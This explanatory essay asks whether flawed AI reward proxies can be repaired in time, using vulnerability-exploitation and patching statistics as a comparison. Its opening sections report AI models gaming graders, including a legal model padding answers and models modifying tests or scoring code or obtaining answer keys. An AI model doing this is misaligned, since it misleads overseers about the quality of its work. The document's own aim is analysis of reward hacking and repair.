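# Software patching races as evidence on whether AI reward proxies can be repaired in time

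## Repairing a flawed objective and patching flawed software

In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the people who chose it intended. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a clear case in a language model trained on legal reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model produced answers, a scoring rule rated them, and training shifted the model toward whatever had rated well. The score rose, but the answers grew longer, filled up with citations and jargon, and stopped committing to a conclusion. Most no longer gave an answer in the required format, and accuracy on a small set of held-out questions fell. The model had learned to score well and had probably not become worse at law. It did no worse than before on the questions it still answered, though there were few of those.

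That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people want and can't measure directly. A common kind is the reward model. Developers collect human judgements of sample answers, train one model to predict those judgements, and then train a chatbot to get high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Automated graders and benchmarks are also proxies. When a grader is a computer program, reward hacking can look a lot like ordinary hacking. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had raised their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, or by obtaining the answer used to check their work. METR had already tried these tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating.

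Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this happens in training. Let r* be the true objective, which nobody can observe, and r̃ the proxy reward used in training. Early on, both rise because answers that score well on r̃ are mostly better answers. Strong optimisation then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data. Having seen few similar examples, the evaluator scores these outputs on superficial marks of quality, so r̃ can keep rising while r* falls.

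Joar Skalse and colleagues formally define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly looser definition that also counts cases where true quality stays flat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised against an imperfect reward model. Performance eventually dropped under a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward.

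David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four varieties, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional kind, selecting the highest scores also selects the luckiest errors in the score. In the extremal kind, which the survey describes, a link between score and quality that holds for ordinary outputs breaks for unusual ones. The causal kind arises when score and quality are correlated but neither causes the other. For example, good legal briefs tend to cite many cases, but adding citations doesn't make a brief good. Only the adversarial kind involves anything like an attacker, an agent that looks for gaps between score and quality.

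A common reply to worries about reward hacking is that people can keep correcting a flawed proxy. In this cycle, called proxy repair, overseers see a model gaming a grader, change the grader, retrain the model if they need to, and start the next round with a better proxy. On this view, the objective doesn't have to be perfect as long as people can fix each flaw before it does much damage.

Some evidence supports the reply. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) cites earlier work in which repeated rounds of RLHF reduced over-optimisation, with diminishing returns. But *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* points out that improving a reward model narrows the gap along an axis the designer anticipated, such as a bias toward long answers, and leaves the overall shape of the proxy unchanged. Repair therefore helps, but whether it helps enough, and in time, depends partly on speed, and software security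 has decades of data on a race that looks similar.

### The argument from software

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is a working method of using it. Attackers look for vulnerabilities and write exploits, vendors write patches, and the hopeful argument about AI borrows the history of that contest:

1. Software defenders have kept correction fast enough.
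2. Proxy repair resembles patching in the respects that matter.
3. So proxy repair can keep up with reward hacking.

Software never became free of exploited flaws, so "fast enough" in premise 1 can only mean that defenders have kept the damage tolerable. Banks and hospitals, for example, still run on networked computers. The conclusion follows only if a similar pace of correction would also keep the damage tolerable when the flaw is in an AI system's objective. Patching data can't establish this, so premise 2 has to include it.

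The pessimistic argument has a different first premise, which is that software defenders have not fixed flaws fast enough, because attackers get in before a patch exists or, long after one does, through machines that nobody updated. The second premise is the same: proxy repair resembles patching in the respects that matter. The conclusion is that proxy repair will fall behind as well.

Both arguments rest on premise 2, so anyone who rejects the comparison between AI objectives and software can't cite a bad year for patching as a warning or a good year as reassurance. Someone who accepts the premise has to consider the whole record, including the parts that count against their view. The record may well be mixed, with defenders keeping up for some kinds of software and not for others. In that case neither sweeping version of premise 1 is true, and what matters is whether repairing a proxy is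 more like patching the first kind or the second.

The two fields should be compared on correction lag, the time from the first exploitation of a flaw until its correction takes effect. The dates needed to measure this lag are harder to establish than one might expect.

### The life of a vulnerability

Six events matter: somebody introduces the flaw, somebody finds it, somebody exploits it, somebody discloses it, the vendor releases a patch, and users install it. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) gives an early scheme of this sort. It draws on the files of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of break-ins, and lists seven possible states of a vulnerability: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death.

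Arbaugh and colleagues date a flaw's introduction from deployment rather than from the programmer's mistake, because a flaw in unreleased software endangers nobody. The date of discovery is often impossible for others to know, because whoever finds a flaw first may never tell anyone.

Someone who finds a flaw may tell only the vendor, post the details to a public mailing list, or do something in between. In July 1998 Terry Gray of the University of Washington announced that the university's widely used mail server had a problem, and he linked to a fix without describing the flaw. Six days later an anonymous message to Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, gave the details, and the same person released a script to exploit the flaw. CERT/CC published its advisory four days after that. The public exploit came six days after Gray's announcement but no days after the technical details.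 Either interval could fairly be called time-to-exploit, the interval from a stated starting event to first known exploitation, so the starting event has to be stated every time.

Exploitation often comes in waves. In the 2000 scheme, "scripting" is the point at which somebody packages an exploit so that people with little skill can use it. The USENIX lecture slide *Life cycle of a security bug, roughly* lists exploitation twice, first by hand before anyone announces the bug, and then by a worm or virus after some people have patched.

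A patch is released once but installed separately on every machine, so Arbaugh and colleagues gave each computer its own life cycle with three states: hardened when it has all its security patches, vulnerable when it lacks at least one, and compromised once an attacker has succeeded. The patch gap is the period in which a fix is public but many machines still lack it. In their scheme, a vulnerability dies when the number of systems it can still exploit becomes insignificant. Administrators never manage to patch everything, so this happens partly because old machines are retired and attackers get bored.

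A flaw's birth, discovery and disclosure have to come in that order. Publicity, scripting and correction can follow in any order, and exploitation can come before disclosure, since a finder who keeps quiet can still attack. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes an example in which attackers combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, an appliance that gives staff remote access to their employer's network. The security firm Volexity discovered the attack and reported it to Ivanti, which has since fixed all three flaws. Outsiders can tell when the flaws were fixed but not when the attackers discovered them, and they can trace the first break-in only as far back as the available logs go. Another security firm, Rapid7, advised customers to look for signs of compromise after installing the patch, because a patch closes the hole but generally does nothing about an intruder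 who is already inside.

### Zero-days, n-days and the two lists

The Ivanti flaws were zero-days. Google's threat analysts define a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited in real attacks before a patch was publicly available (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). An n-day is a vulnerability that people already know about, through disclosure or a patch, and that attackers can still exploit wherever the patch is missing. A flaw can be a zero-day first and an n-day later, so anyone who counts them needs a rule. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, counts a flaw as an n-day only if it was first exploited after the patch, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, which matthewnichols (2024) relayed on a Google forum.

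Counting flaws also requires everyone to use the same name for the same flaw. A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier is a unique label for a publicly known vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-111357 for one of the Ivanti flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the scheme, and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains the process. An authorised body, often the vendor itself, reserves a number and later publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference. The record's date is a poor guide to when anything else happened. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo assigns CVE numbers, told IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that some flaws get one almost at once while others wait weeks or months.

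CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in real attacks, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even those against a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw does not count, nor does a researcher's demonstration that an exploit would work. The firm VulnCheck runs a similar list.

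The catalogue has legal force for US federal civilian agencies. It began in 2021 under a directive that CISA (2026) replaced in June. The new directive, BOD 26-04, sets deadlines partly by whether a flaw is in the catalogue. A listing doesn't show when attacks began. Cisco published an advisory about a flaw in its identity-management product on 16 September 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* reports that CISA listed the flaw the same day, on evidence that attackers were already using it. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, noticed that some entries seemed to have no public report of an attack. CISA confirmed to its reporters that attackers had used every flaw on the list, but outsiders can't work out a time-to-exploit from that.

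### Matching the events

Each event in the life of a vulnerability has a rough counterpart in the repair of a reward proxy. The last column marks the matches a sceptic could reasonably dispute.

| Software | Proxy repair | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor ships code with a flaw | Developers put a flawed grader to use | Close |
| Someone finds the flaw | Training turns up outputs that the grader overrates | Doubtful |
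| Someone exploits it | The model's behaviour games the grader | Doubtful |
| Someone discloses it | Overseers notice | Doubtful |
| The vendor releases a patch | Developers change the grader | Close |
| Users install the patch | The retrained model reaches users | Doubtful |

The correction lag for software runs from the first attack until the patch is installed, and for AI it runs from the first gamed score until there is a retrained model that no longer uses the trick. Correcting the grader does not by itself change a model that has already learned to game the old grader, much as a patch does not remove an intruder who has already broken in.

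Noticing the flaw, which the table lists as a single row, can be difficult. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers mainly see two curves during RLHF, the reward and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. When a model hacks its reward, the reward rises, as it should, and the KL divergence stays within its limit, so both look healthy while quality falls. Only a separate evaluation that plays no part in training will reveal the loss, and according to the paper, developers frequently omit that evaluation or run it only at the end. The start of the correction lag may then go unrecorded, as it does when a network intruder leaves no trace.

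### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new case thought to resemble them. For example, an insurer might price a young driver's policy from the accidents of other young drivers. But every new case belongs to many classes. The same driver might also be a nurse who lives in the country, and the accident rate for country nurses may be quite different.

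The evidence from software depends just as much on which cases are counted. The share of flaws that attackers exploit may be reassuringly low among all those with a CVE identifier, since that list includes publicly known flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. In the KEV catalogue the share is 100%, because only exploited flaws are listed. But the catalogue also excludes flaws without a clear remedy, so it may omit the worst failures of correction. Arbaugh and colleagues found that computers stayed open to attack long after a fix was available, which seems to count against optimism about timely repair. However, they studied only the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents in CERT/CC's files, and they note that victims chose whether to report incidents.

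The comparison also depends on which AI case is chosen. A model that one company runs on its own servers might resemble a web service, where the vendor only has to update its own copy. A model that thousands of people have downloaded might resemble an office router that nobody maintains. A bug in a grader's test code is an ordinary software bug, whereas a reward model's bias toward long answers has no faulty line of code to correct.

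More patching data won't settle which of these classes is the right one. That is a judgement about resemblance, a more specific version of premise 2, and it can determine the answer before anyone has looked at the intervals. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the class and the event that starts the clock before they see the numbers, then checking how much the answer changes under another choice that a reasonable opponent would make.

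## How quickly vulnerabilities are exploited

Estimates of time-to-exploit for 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days, and all of them may be calculated correctly. Analysts have to choose a starting event, which could be public disclosure, the publication of a CVE record or the release of a patch. They also have to choose an end event, such as a working exploit, a first attack or a listing in a catalogue of exploited flaws, and a statistic to summarise hundreds of cases. News stories tend to report the number without mentioning these choices.

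### PHP2Shell, timed several ways

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). In October 2026 its maintainers patched two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif had told the maintainers about the problem on 11 August. The plan was to keep it secret until the patch came out.

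PHP2Shell could be said to have become public at any of at least five moments over 23 hours. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives the times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The CVE numbers began to circulate at about 15:00 on 20 October, without technical details. Around 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. At 07:41 the next morning, Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, published versions that already contained the fix. GitHub's advisories followed at 13:34, and the official patch was due at 14:00.

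Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, first saw a request from a tool named after the bug at 03:59 on 21 October, 13 hours after the CVE numbers leaked and 10 hours before the official patch. The time-to-exploit is therefore plus 13 hours if measured from the leak, or minus 10 hours if measured from the patch. It also isn't clear that this request should count as exploitation, since senders labelled about a third of the traffic from such tools as defensive, for example as an authorised check for exposed servers.

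An earlier candidate comes from MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers. CJ Moses reported on the company's security blog that MadPot had recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before disclosure. His post is a primary source for the four-day figure in the press. Amazon says the request suggests an attacker because it came through a commercial anonymisation network while the flaws were still secret, as quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaws, and the known leaks can't explain it because they all came later. More attempts reached the decoys from about 02:00 on 21 October, but Amazon could not tell whether those would have worked on real systems, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

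The other widely repeated figure, 19 minutes, is much less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) took it from a conference talk on 11 November by Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, who said that the first reported attempts came 19 minutes after the bug became public. These can't have been the first attempts anywhere, because Amazon and Fastly had both logged activity hours before the patch. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, also reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. O'Brien may have meant the first attempts that one set of sensors detected after the patch. A mix-up is also possible, because the article gives 19 minutes again as the time taken to detect an unrelated attack on a Dutch institute.

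All of these are attempts, and evidence of success took longer to arrive. Sophos reported a breach but withdrew the report on 22 October. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, retracted a similar statement three days later, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of Perplexity then recorded attackers running code on his decoy servers, which he had deliberately set up to favour the attackers. The first confirmed break-ins at real organisations came from a campaign that began on 23 October, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that CISA added both flaws to its catalogue the following Tuesday.

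| Event that stops the clock | Date | Interval from the official patch |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on Amazon's decoys | 17 October | −4 days |
| First tool named after the bug in Fastly's traffic | 21 October, 03:59 | −10 hours |
| Start of the campaign behind the first confirmed break-ins | 23 October | +2 days |
| CISA's listing | 27 October | +6 days |

Someone compiling statistics could justify using any row of this table. By CISA's standard, which counts even a failed attempt on a decoy, attackers exploited PHP2Shell four days before the patch. But about three weeks after the patch, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed despite millions of attempts, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), though more may still be discovered.

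The measured time to exploitation also depends on who is monitoring. WordPress, the website-building software, patched a critical flaw known as wp2shell on 17 July 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the company's firewalls first detected probing at 23:29 UTC that evening. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoys, which span some 700 sensors, detected their first probe at 08:12 the next morning, almost nine hours later. The first observed attack therefore shows only that attacks had begun by then.

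### Four series that seem to disagree

The best-known series, from Mandiant, measures the time from a patch's release to first exploitation. The average was 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest value as an estimated −7 days, based on Mandiant's investigations in 2025. A negative value means that exploitation began before the patch was released. The news site AlgeriaTech gives −1 for 2024, but it is a shaky source that also reports a mean of 44 days for 2025 just before citing Mandiant's −7.

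This average must include zero-days, because a mean measured from the patch can't be negative unless attackers exploited some of the flaws before it. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* confirms this for 2023, describing the average as covering exploitation before or after a patch. Mandiant's sample for that year had 138 exploited flaws, which the summary that matthewnichols relayed splits into 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. The average therefore depends on both how often attackers exploit flaws before a patch and how quickly they exploit them after one. If zero-days become more common, the average falls even when attackers take as long as before to exploit patched flaws.

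Kutscher gives no rule for how Mandiant treats extreme values, which could matter a lot. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, yet defenders had ten days to patch nine of the ten flaws. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that some of the dates in the 2023 sample are estimates, and that victims and vendors often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter. A date known only to the quarter can be wrong by weeks, so the difference between −1 and −7 days shouldn't carry much weight.

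The date of first exploitation is also a poor guide to when most attackers arrive. At least two groups attacked the Microsoft SharePoint flaw known as ToolShell before it was patched in July 2025, and three more attacked it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An average of the time from patch to first exploitation counts ToolShell as a single negative number because the attacks began before the patch, but patching promptly would still have helped against the three later groups.

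The security vendor StackHawk (2026) quotes separate Google figures for n-days, the flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages match 5, 12 and 23 of the 41 n-days in the 2023 sample, which is presumably their source. Some attackers are very fast, but even among patched flaws that were eventually exploited, more than 40% were not exploited in the first month.

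VulnCheck measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. It counts every flaw that entered VulnCheck's catalogue in the period (495 in the half-year), however old the flaw is. Although the median time got shorter, the share of flaws that attackers had exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%.

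Rapid7 looks at a narrower group, the 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity that it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) gives an average of three days from public disclosure to exploitation, with 71% of exploitation inside the first week. The remaining 29% can have averaged only about ten days, even if all the others were exploited on day zero. (This assumes that the average is a mean and that no value is negative.) A single flaw exploited two years after disclosure would raise the average far above three days, so the sample must consist almost entirely of recently disclosed flaws.

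Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig created the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that many well-known people in the industry have endorsed (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It measures the time from a CVE's publication date to confirmed exploitation and groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. The median falls from 771 days for 2018 to zero for 2025.

| Series | Clock starts | Flaws counted | Latest result |
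|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked, zero-days included | Mean of −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | All flaws newly listed as exploited, of any age | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Public disclosure | 43 severe, newly exploited flaws | Average of 3 days (third quarter of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | Exploited flaws with that year's CVE number | Median of 0 days (2025 and 2026) |

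Much of the spread comes from how the sources count older flaws. If attackers first exploit a 2019 flaw in the spring of 2026, VulnCheck includes the delay of about seven years in its 2026 figures. The Zero Day Clock counts it under 2019, so its 2026 median doesn't change. This is how VulnCheck can find that 29% of its 2025 cases were exploited on or before publication day, while the Zero Day Clock, which draws partly on VulnCheck's catalogue, gets 54%.

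Estimates of how quickly flaws are exploited also depend on the choice of statistic. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from a severe flaw's publication to its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, while the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The typical time in 2025 was therefore five days by the median but about a month by the mean, because a minority of slow cases raises the mean and has little effect on the median.

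### Attacks that have not happened yet

Grouping flaws by their year of publication makes exploitation look faster in recent years even if attackers haven't sped up, because the slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. Suppose that attackers will eventually exploit 100 of the flaws published on a certain day, 25 of them on day 0, 20 on day 20 and 55 on day 400. The median time to exploitation is 400 days, since more than half of the attacks come on day 400. An analyst who looks after six months sees only the first 45 attacks. Because 25 of those came on day 0, the median appears to be 0 days, and the share of exploited flaws hit on day 0 appears to be 56%, although it will end up at 25%.

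The yearly results in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* show how large this effect could be. The last column below, added here, gives the longest delay that a flaw published on 1 January of each year could have shown by 11 May 2026, when the project last had its figures audited.

| CVE year | Exploited flaws | Median (days) | Exploited on or before publication day | Longest possible delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
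| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 3,052 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 1,956 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 1,226 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | 861 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 54% | 495 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 68% | 130 |

A flaw published in 2025 or 2026 could not have shown the 771-day delay that was typical for 2018, because not enough time has passed. The 2026 row also covers only 44 flaws. Mandiant's figures miss long delays too. Its 2023 sample contained flaws disclosed in 2023 and was published in October 2024, so it can't include a flaw from December 2023 that attackers first used two years later. Anyone who times reward hacks will have the same problem, since a grader that has been in use for a month can only show hacks that took less than a month.

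Giving every group of flaws the same observation time fixes this, for example by counting how many flaws are exploited within 31 days of publication. Garrity's medians avoid the problem by grouping flaws according to when evidence of exploitation appeared. But when the number of new CVEs jumps, as it did by 45% in half a year, attackers have more young flaws to choose from, so the typical age of an exploited flaw can fall without anyone working faster.

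Delays for the oldest flaws in the series are distorted because nobody was keeping lists of exploited flaws at the time. CISA's catalogue began in November 2021. If a flaw was published on 1 July 2018 and attackers used it the next day, but CISA's listing supplies the date of exploitation, the recorded delay is at least 1,200 days instead of one. The Zero Day Clock reduces this distortion by taking earlier dates for pre-2022 flaws from a VulnCheck database of exploit code. However, the date of some exploit code isn't the date of an attack, so the early and late parts of the series measure somewhat different things. The errors at both ends of the series exaggerate the speed-up, because old flaws appear to have been exploited more slowly than they were and new ones more quickly.

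### Brian Martin's case against the Zero Day Clock

Brian Martin, who blogs as Jericho, works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database from the firm Flashpoint. In *Zero Day Clock*, he welcomed the idea of the project but criticized its data. VulnDB is a rival product, but most of his points can be checked without trusting it.

The Zero Day Clock has defined time-to-exploit in three ways. One page of its site measured it from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and another from public disclosure to the availability of a confirmed exploit. These are different quantities, because someone can publish an exploit that no attacker ever uses, and attackers can use one that nobody publishes. An earlier description ended the measurement when demonstration code appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

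His second objection is that the catalogues started late. Almost nobody was recording exploitation systematically in 2018, and he suspects that this produces much of the dramatic fall. He dates the start of CISA's catalogue to October 2022, about a year after it actually began, but his objection doesn't depend on the exact month.

His third objection is that the clock uses CVE dates, which can lag behind disclosure by years. This is probably the most damaging objection for the clock's zero-day figures. CVE-1999-0145, for example, is a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that was disclosed in 1983. Suppose a researcher discloses a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 10 March and its CVE record appears on 20 March. The true delay is nine days, but measuring from the CVE record gives minus ten, so the clock counts the flaw as a zero-day. For 2024, Jericho found 320 zero-days on the dashboard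 and 89 in VulnDB.

Part of that difference comes from the project's rule, which counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it on or before the day of publication. Many of the project's sources give only dates, so a flaw like wp2shell, which attackers began probing late on the day of the patch, could count as a zero-day even though the patch came first.

The project does not appear to have answered him directly. Its current method requires confirmed exploitation for every flaw and discards delays below −180 days as likely artefacts of late CVE records. But it still treats the CVE's publication as disclosure, so his main objection stands. The audit in May does little to address that objection. It checked that the published rules reproduce the published numbers and that the forecasting curve fits them closely, but a curve can closely fit skewed data.

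StackHawk defends the clock's mean on different grounds. The mean leaves out the top and bottom 5% of values, so a few extreme zero-days can't drag it down, and StackHawk concludes that it can only turn negative if most cases have moved to before disclosure. But the trimmed mean can be negative even when most flaws are exploited after disclosure. Suppose that, of 100 flaws, 15 are exploited 100 days before disclosure and 85 are exploited one day after. Without the five lowest and five highest values, the mean is about −10 days. Trimming also can't account for slow attacks that haven't happened yet, though StackHawk acknowledges that 2026 is a partial year.

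The numbers also shift between editions. Resilient Cyber quotes a median of 84 days for 2021, while the audited table lists 68 days. The forecasts vary more. Tom's Hardware reports a prediction of one hour for 2027, Infosecurity Magazine reports one minute for the same year, and Jericho discusses one minute for 2028. None of these forecasts deserves much confidence, given how the curve is built.

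### How much of the acceleration holds up

Martin thinks the chart mostly shows skewed data, though he admits he can't prove it without the raw data. He may be overstating this slightly. Multiplying the clock's yearly totals by its zero-day shares gives about 150 flaws exploited on or before publication day for 2021, about 210 for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 260 for 2025. Attacks that have yet to happen can't change these counts, which roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Late CVE records and wider coverage could still inflate them. Garrity links the jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 to security firms that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plugins on a large scale.

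The change is less dramatic when CVEs are observed for equal lengths of time. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, and he considers the trend steady. The earlier figures are presumably also half-year counts, since he groups CVEs by half-year. Rapid7, however, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed severe flaws rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Rapid7 counts different flaws from VulnCheck, the source of Garrity's figures. VulnCheck's larger catalogue seems the better guide to overall volume, and it shows no surge in early exploitation since 2024.

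The evidence seems solid that attackers now routinely attack prominent, internet-facing software within hours or days of a flaw's disclosure. Amazon saw attempts on React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025, according to Moses's blog. For a critical flaw in Drupal, another website-building system, F5 (2026) found the first attempts two days after disclosure in May 2026 and none before it. These are famous cases, so they can't show what is typical. Such speed also isn't entirely new, since the exploit for the University of Washington's mail server in 1998 came out together with the technical details. The long fall in Mandiant's figure from 63 days to 5 also suggests that exploitation has become faster. That fall is probably too large to be an artefact of rough dates, though growth in zero-days accounts for part of it. The claim that defenders once had two years to deal with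 a typical exploited flaw and now have a day is much less secure.

All of these intervals describe a small minority of flaws. The Zero Day Clock puts confirmed exploitation at roughly 1.5% of published CVEs. In VulnCheck's data, newly listed exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Rapid7's figure for severe flaws in 2025 is 0.8%. These shares are somewhat too low, because attackers will exploit some of the newer flaws later and some attacks go undetected. Even so, the large majority of published flaws have no known exploitation. If analysts included them, there would be no median time-to-exploit, because the middle flaw would have no exploitation date.

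VulnCheck's figures on exploited flaws give a rough idea of how often patching could have come before an attack. Attackers had exploited just under a quarter of the flaws it listed in the first half of 2026 by the day the CVE appeared, and for most of these, installing a published fix quickly would have been too late. For about half of all the flaws listed, the first known attack came more than 80 days after the CVE appeared.

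## How long patches take to reach the systems that need them

PHP's maintainers released the PHP2Shell patch in October 2026, 71 days after they learned of the flaws. Those 71 days are their fix time, which runs from when a vendor learns of a vulnerability to when it releases a patch. Deployment time runs from the patch's release, or from some later event, until a given system has installed it. People call both "time-to-patch", which is confusing because different people are responsible for them. Website owners had no PHP patch to install until the maintainers released one, and the maintainers can do little about owners who ignore it after that.

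When an AI developer runs its model only on its own servers, nearly all of the delay is the time it takes to develop a fix. Software vendors' delays in producing patches are therefore a better warning for that developer than customers' delays in installing them. Both delays matter for models that users download.

### From report to patch

The best-known record of fix times comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team gives each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. Ryan Schoen's 2022 review, *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, found that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix bugs reported in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Over the three years, Linux developers averaged 25 days, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109.

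These figures are several years old, and the conditions favoured fast patching. Experts wrote the reports, most of the vendors were large, and all of them faced a public deadline. A vendor with 90 days may well use most of them, so the 52-day average doesn't show how quickly a vendor could move if attackers were already using the flaw. PHP2Shell took longer than the 2021 average, but one case can't establish a trend.

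### From patch to installation

Linux developers were among the fastest to fix flaws in Schoen's review, yet organisations took 820 days to close half of the Linux flaws on their machines. That figure comes from the seventh volume of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, which analysed scans from nearly 500 organisations for flaws published from 2017 to 2020. The same organisations closed half of Microsoft's flaws in 28 days and half of Google's in 15. The 820 days don't describe every Linux machine, because Red Hat, which distributes its own version of Linux, is listed separately at 176 days.

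The most widely quoted recent figures come from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition looks at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. In 2025 the median time to patch one of these flaws fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. Culafi (2026), in *Verizon DBIR*, adds that they partly fixed another 58% and did not fix 16% at all.

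A survival curve, which plots the share of vulnerable systems still unpatched over time, gives a fuller picture than any of these numbers. Verizon's curve uses more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. Each record is an "instance", meaning one flaw on one machine. Abbasi, in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Another 9%, or about 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon.

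Even the best-performing organisations fix only 30–40% of instances within a week of detection, according to Verizon's report, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The share of machines left unpatched varies greatly by type of software. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) shows that it is highest for development tools, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely. All of these data predate the latest frontier AI models, as Verizon (2026) points out.

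### Why 9, 43 and 87 days can all be right

Abbasi also reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. In October 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's published medians of 87 days for known exploited vulnerabilities and 107 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Moody's used data that the firm Bitsight collected in February on vulnerabilities disclosed over the previous two years.

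| Median | What has to be patched | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine | Detection |
| 43 days (Verizon) | One flaw on every affected machine in an organisation | Probably detection |
| 87 days (Moody's) | A known exploited flaw | Apparently public disclosure |

All three numbers could describe a single company. Suppose the company's scanner finds a flaw on 100 machines 44 days after the flaw becomes public. Staff patch half of the machines within 9 days of the scan and the last one 43 days after it, which is 87 days after disclosure.

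How a study counts unfinished work can make just as much difference. The Cyentia Institute shows this with a sample of 1,000 instances, of which 750 were closed and 250 were still open when the data ended. Among the closed ones, the median time to closure is 20 days and the mean is 70. Counting the open ones as closed on the day they were last seen raises the median to 24 and the mean to 108. Neither method is right, because the first ignores the slowest cases and the second assumes closures that haven't happened.

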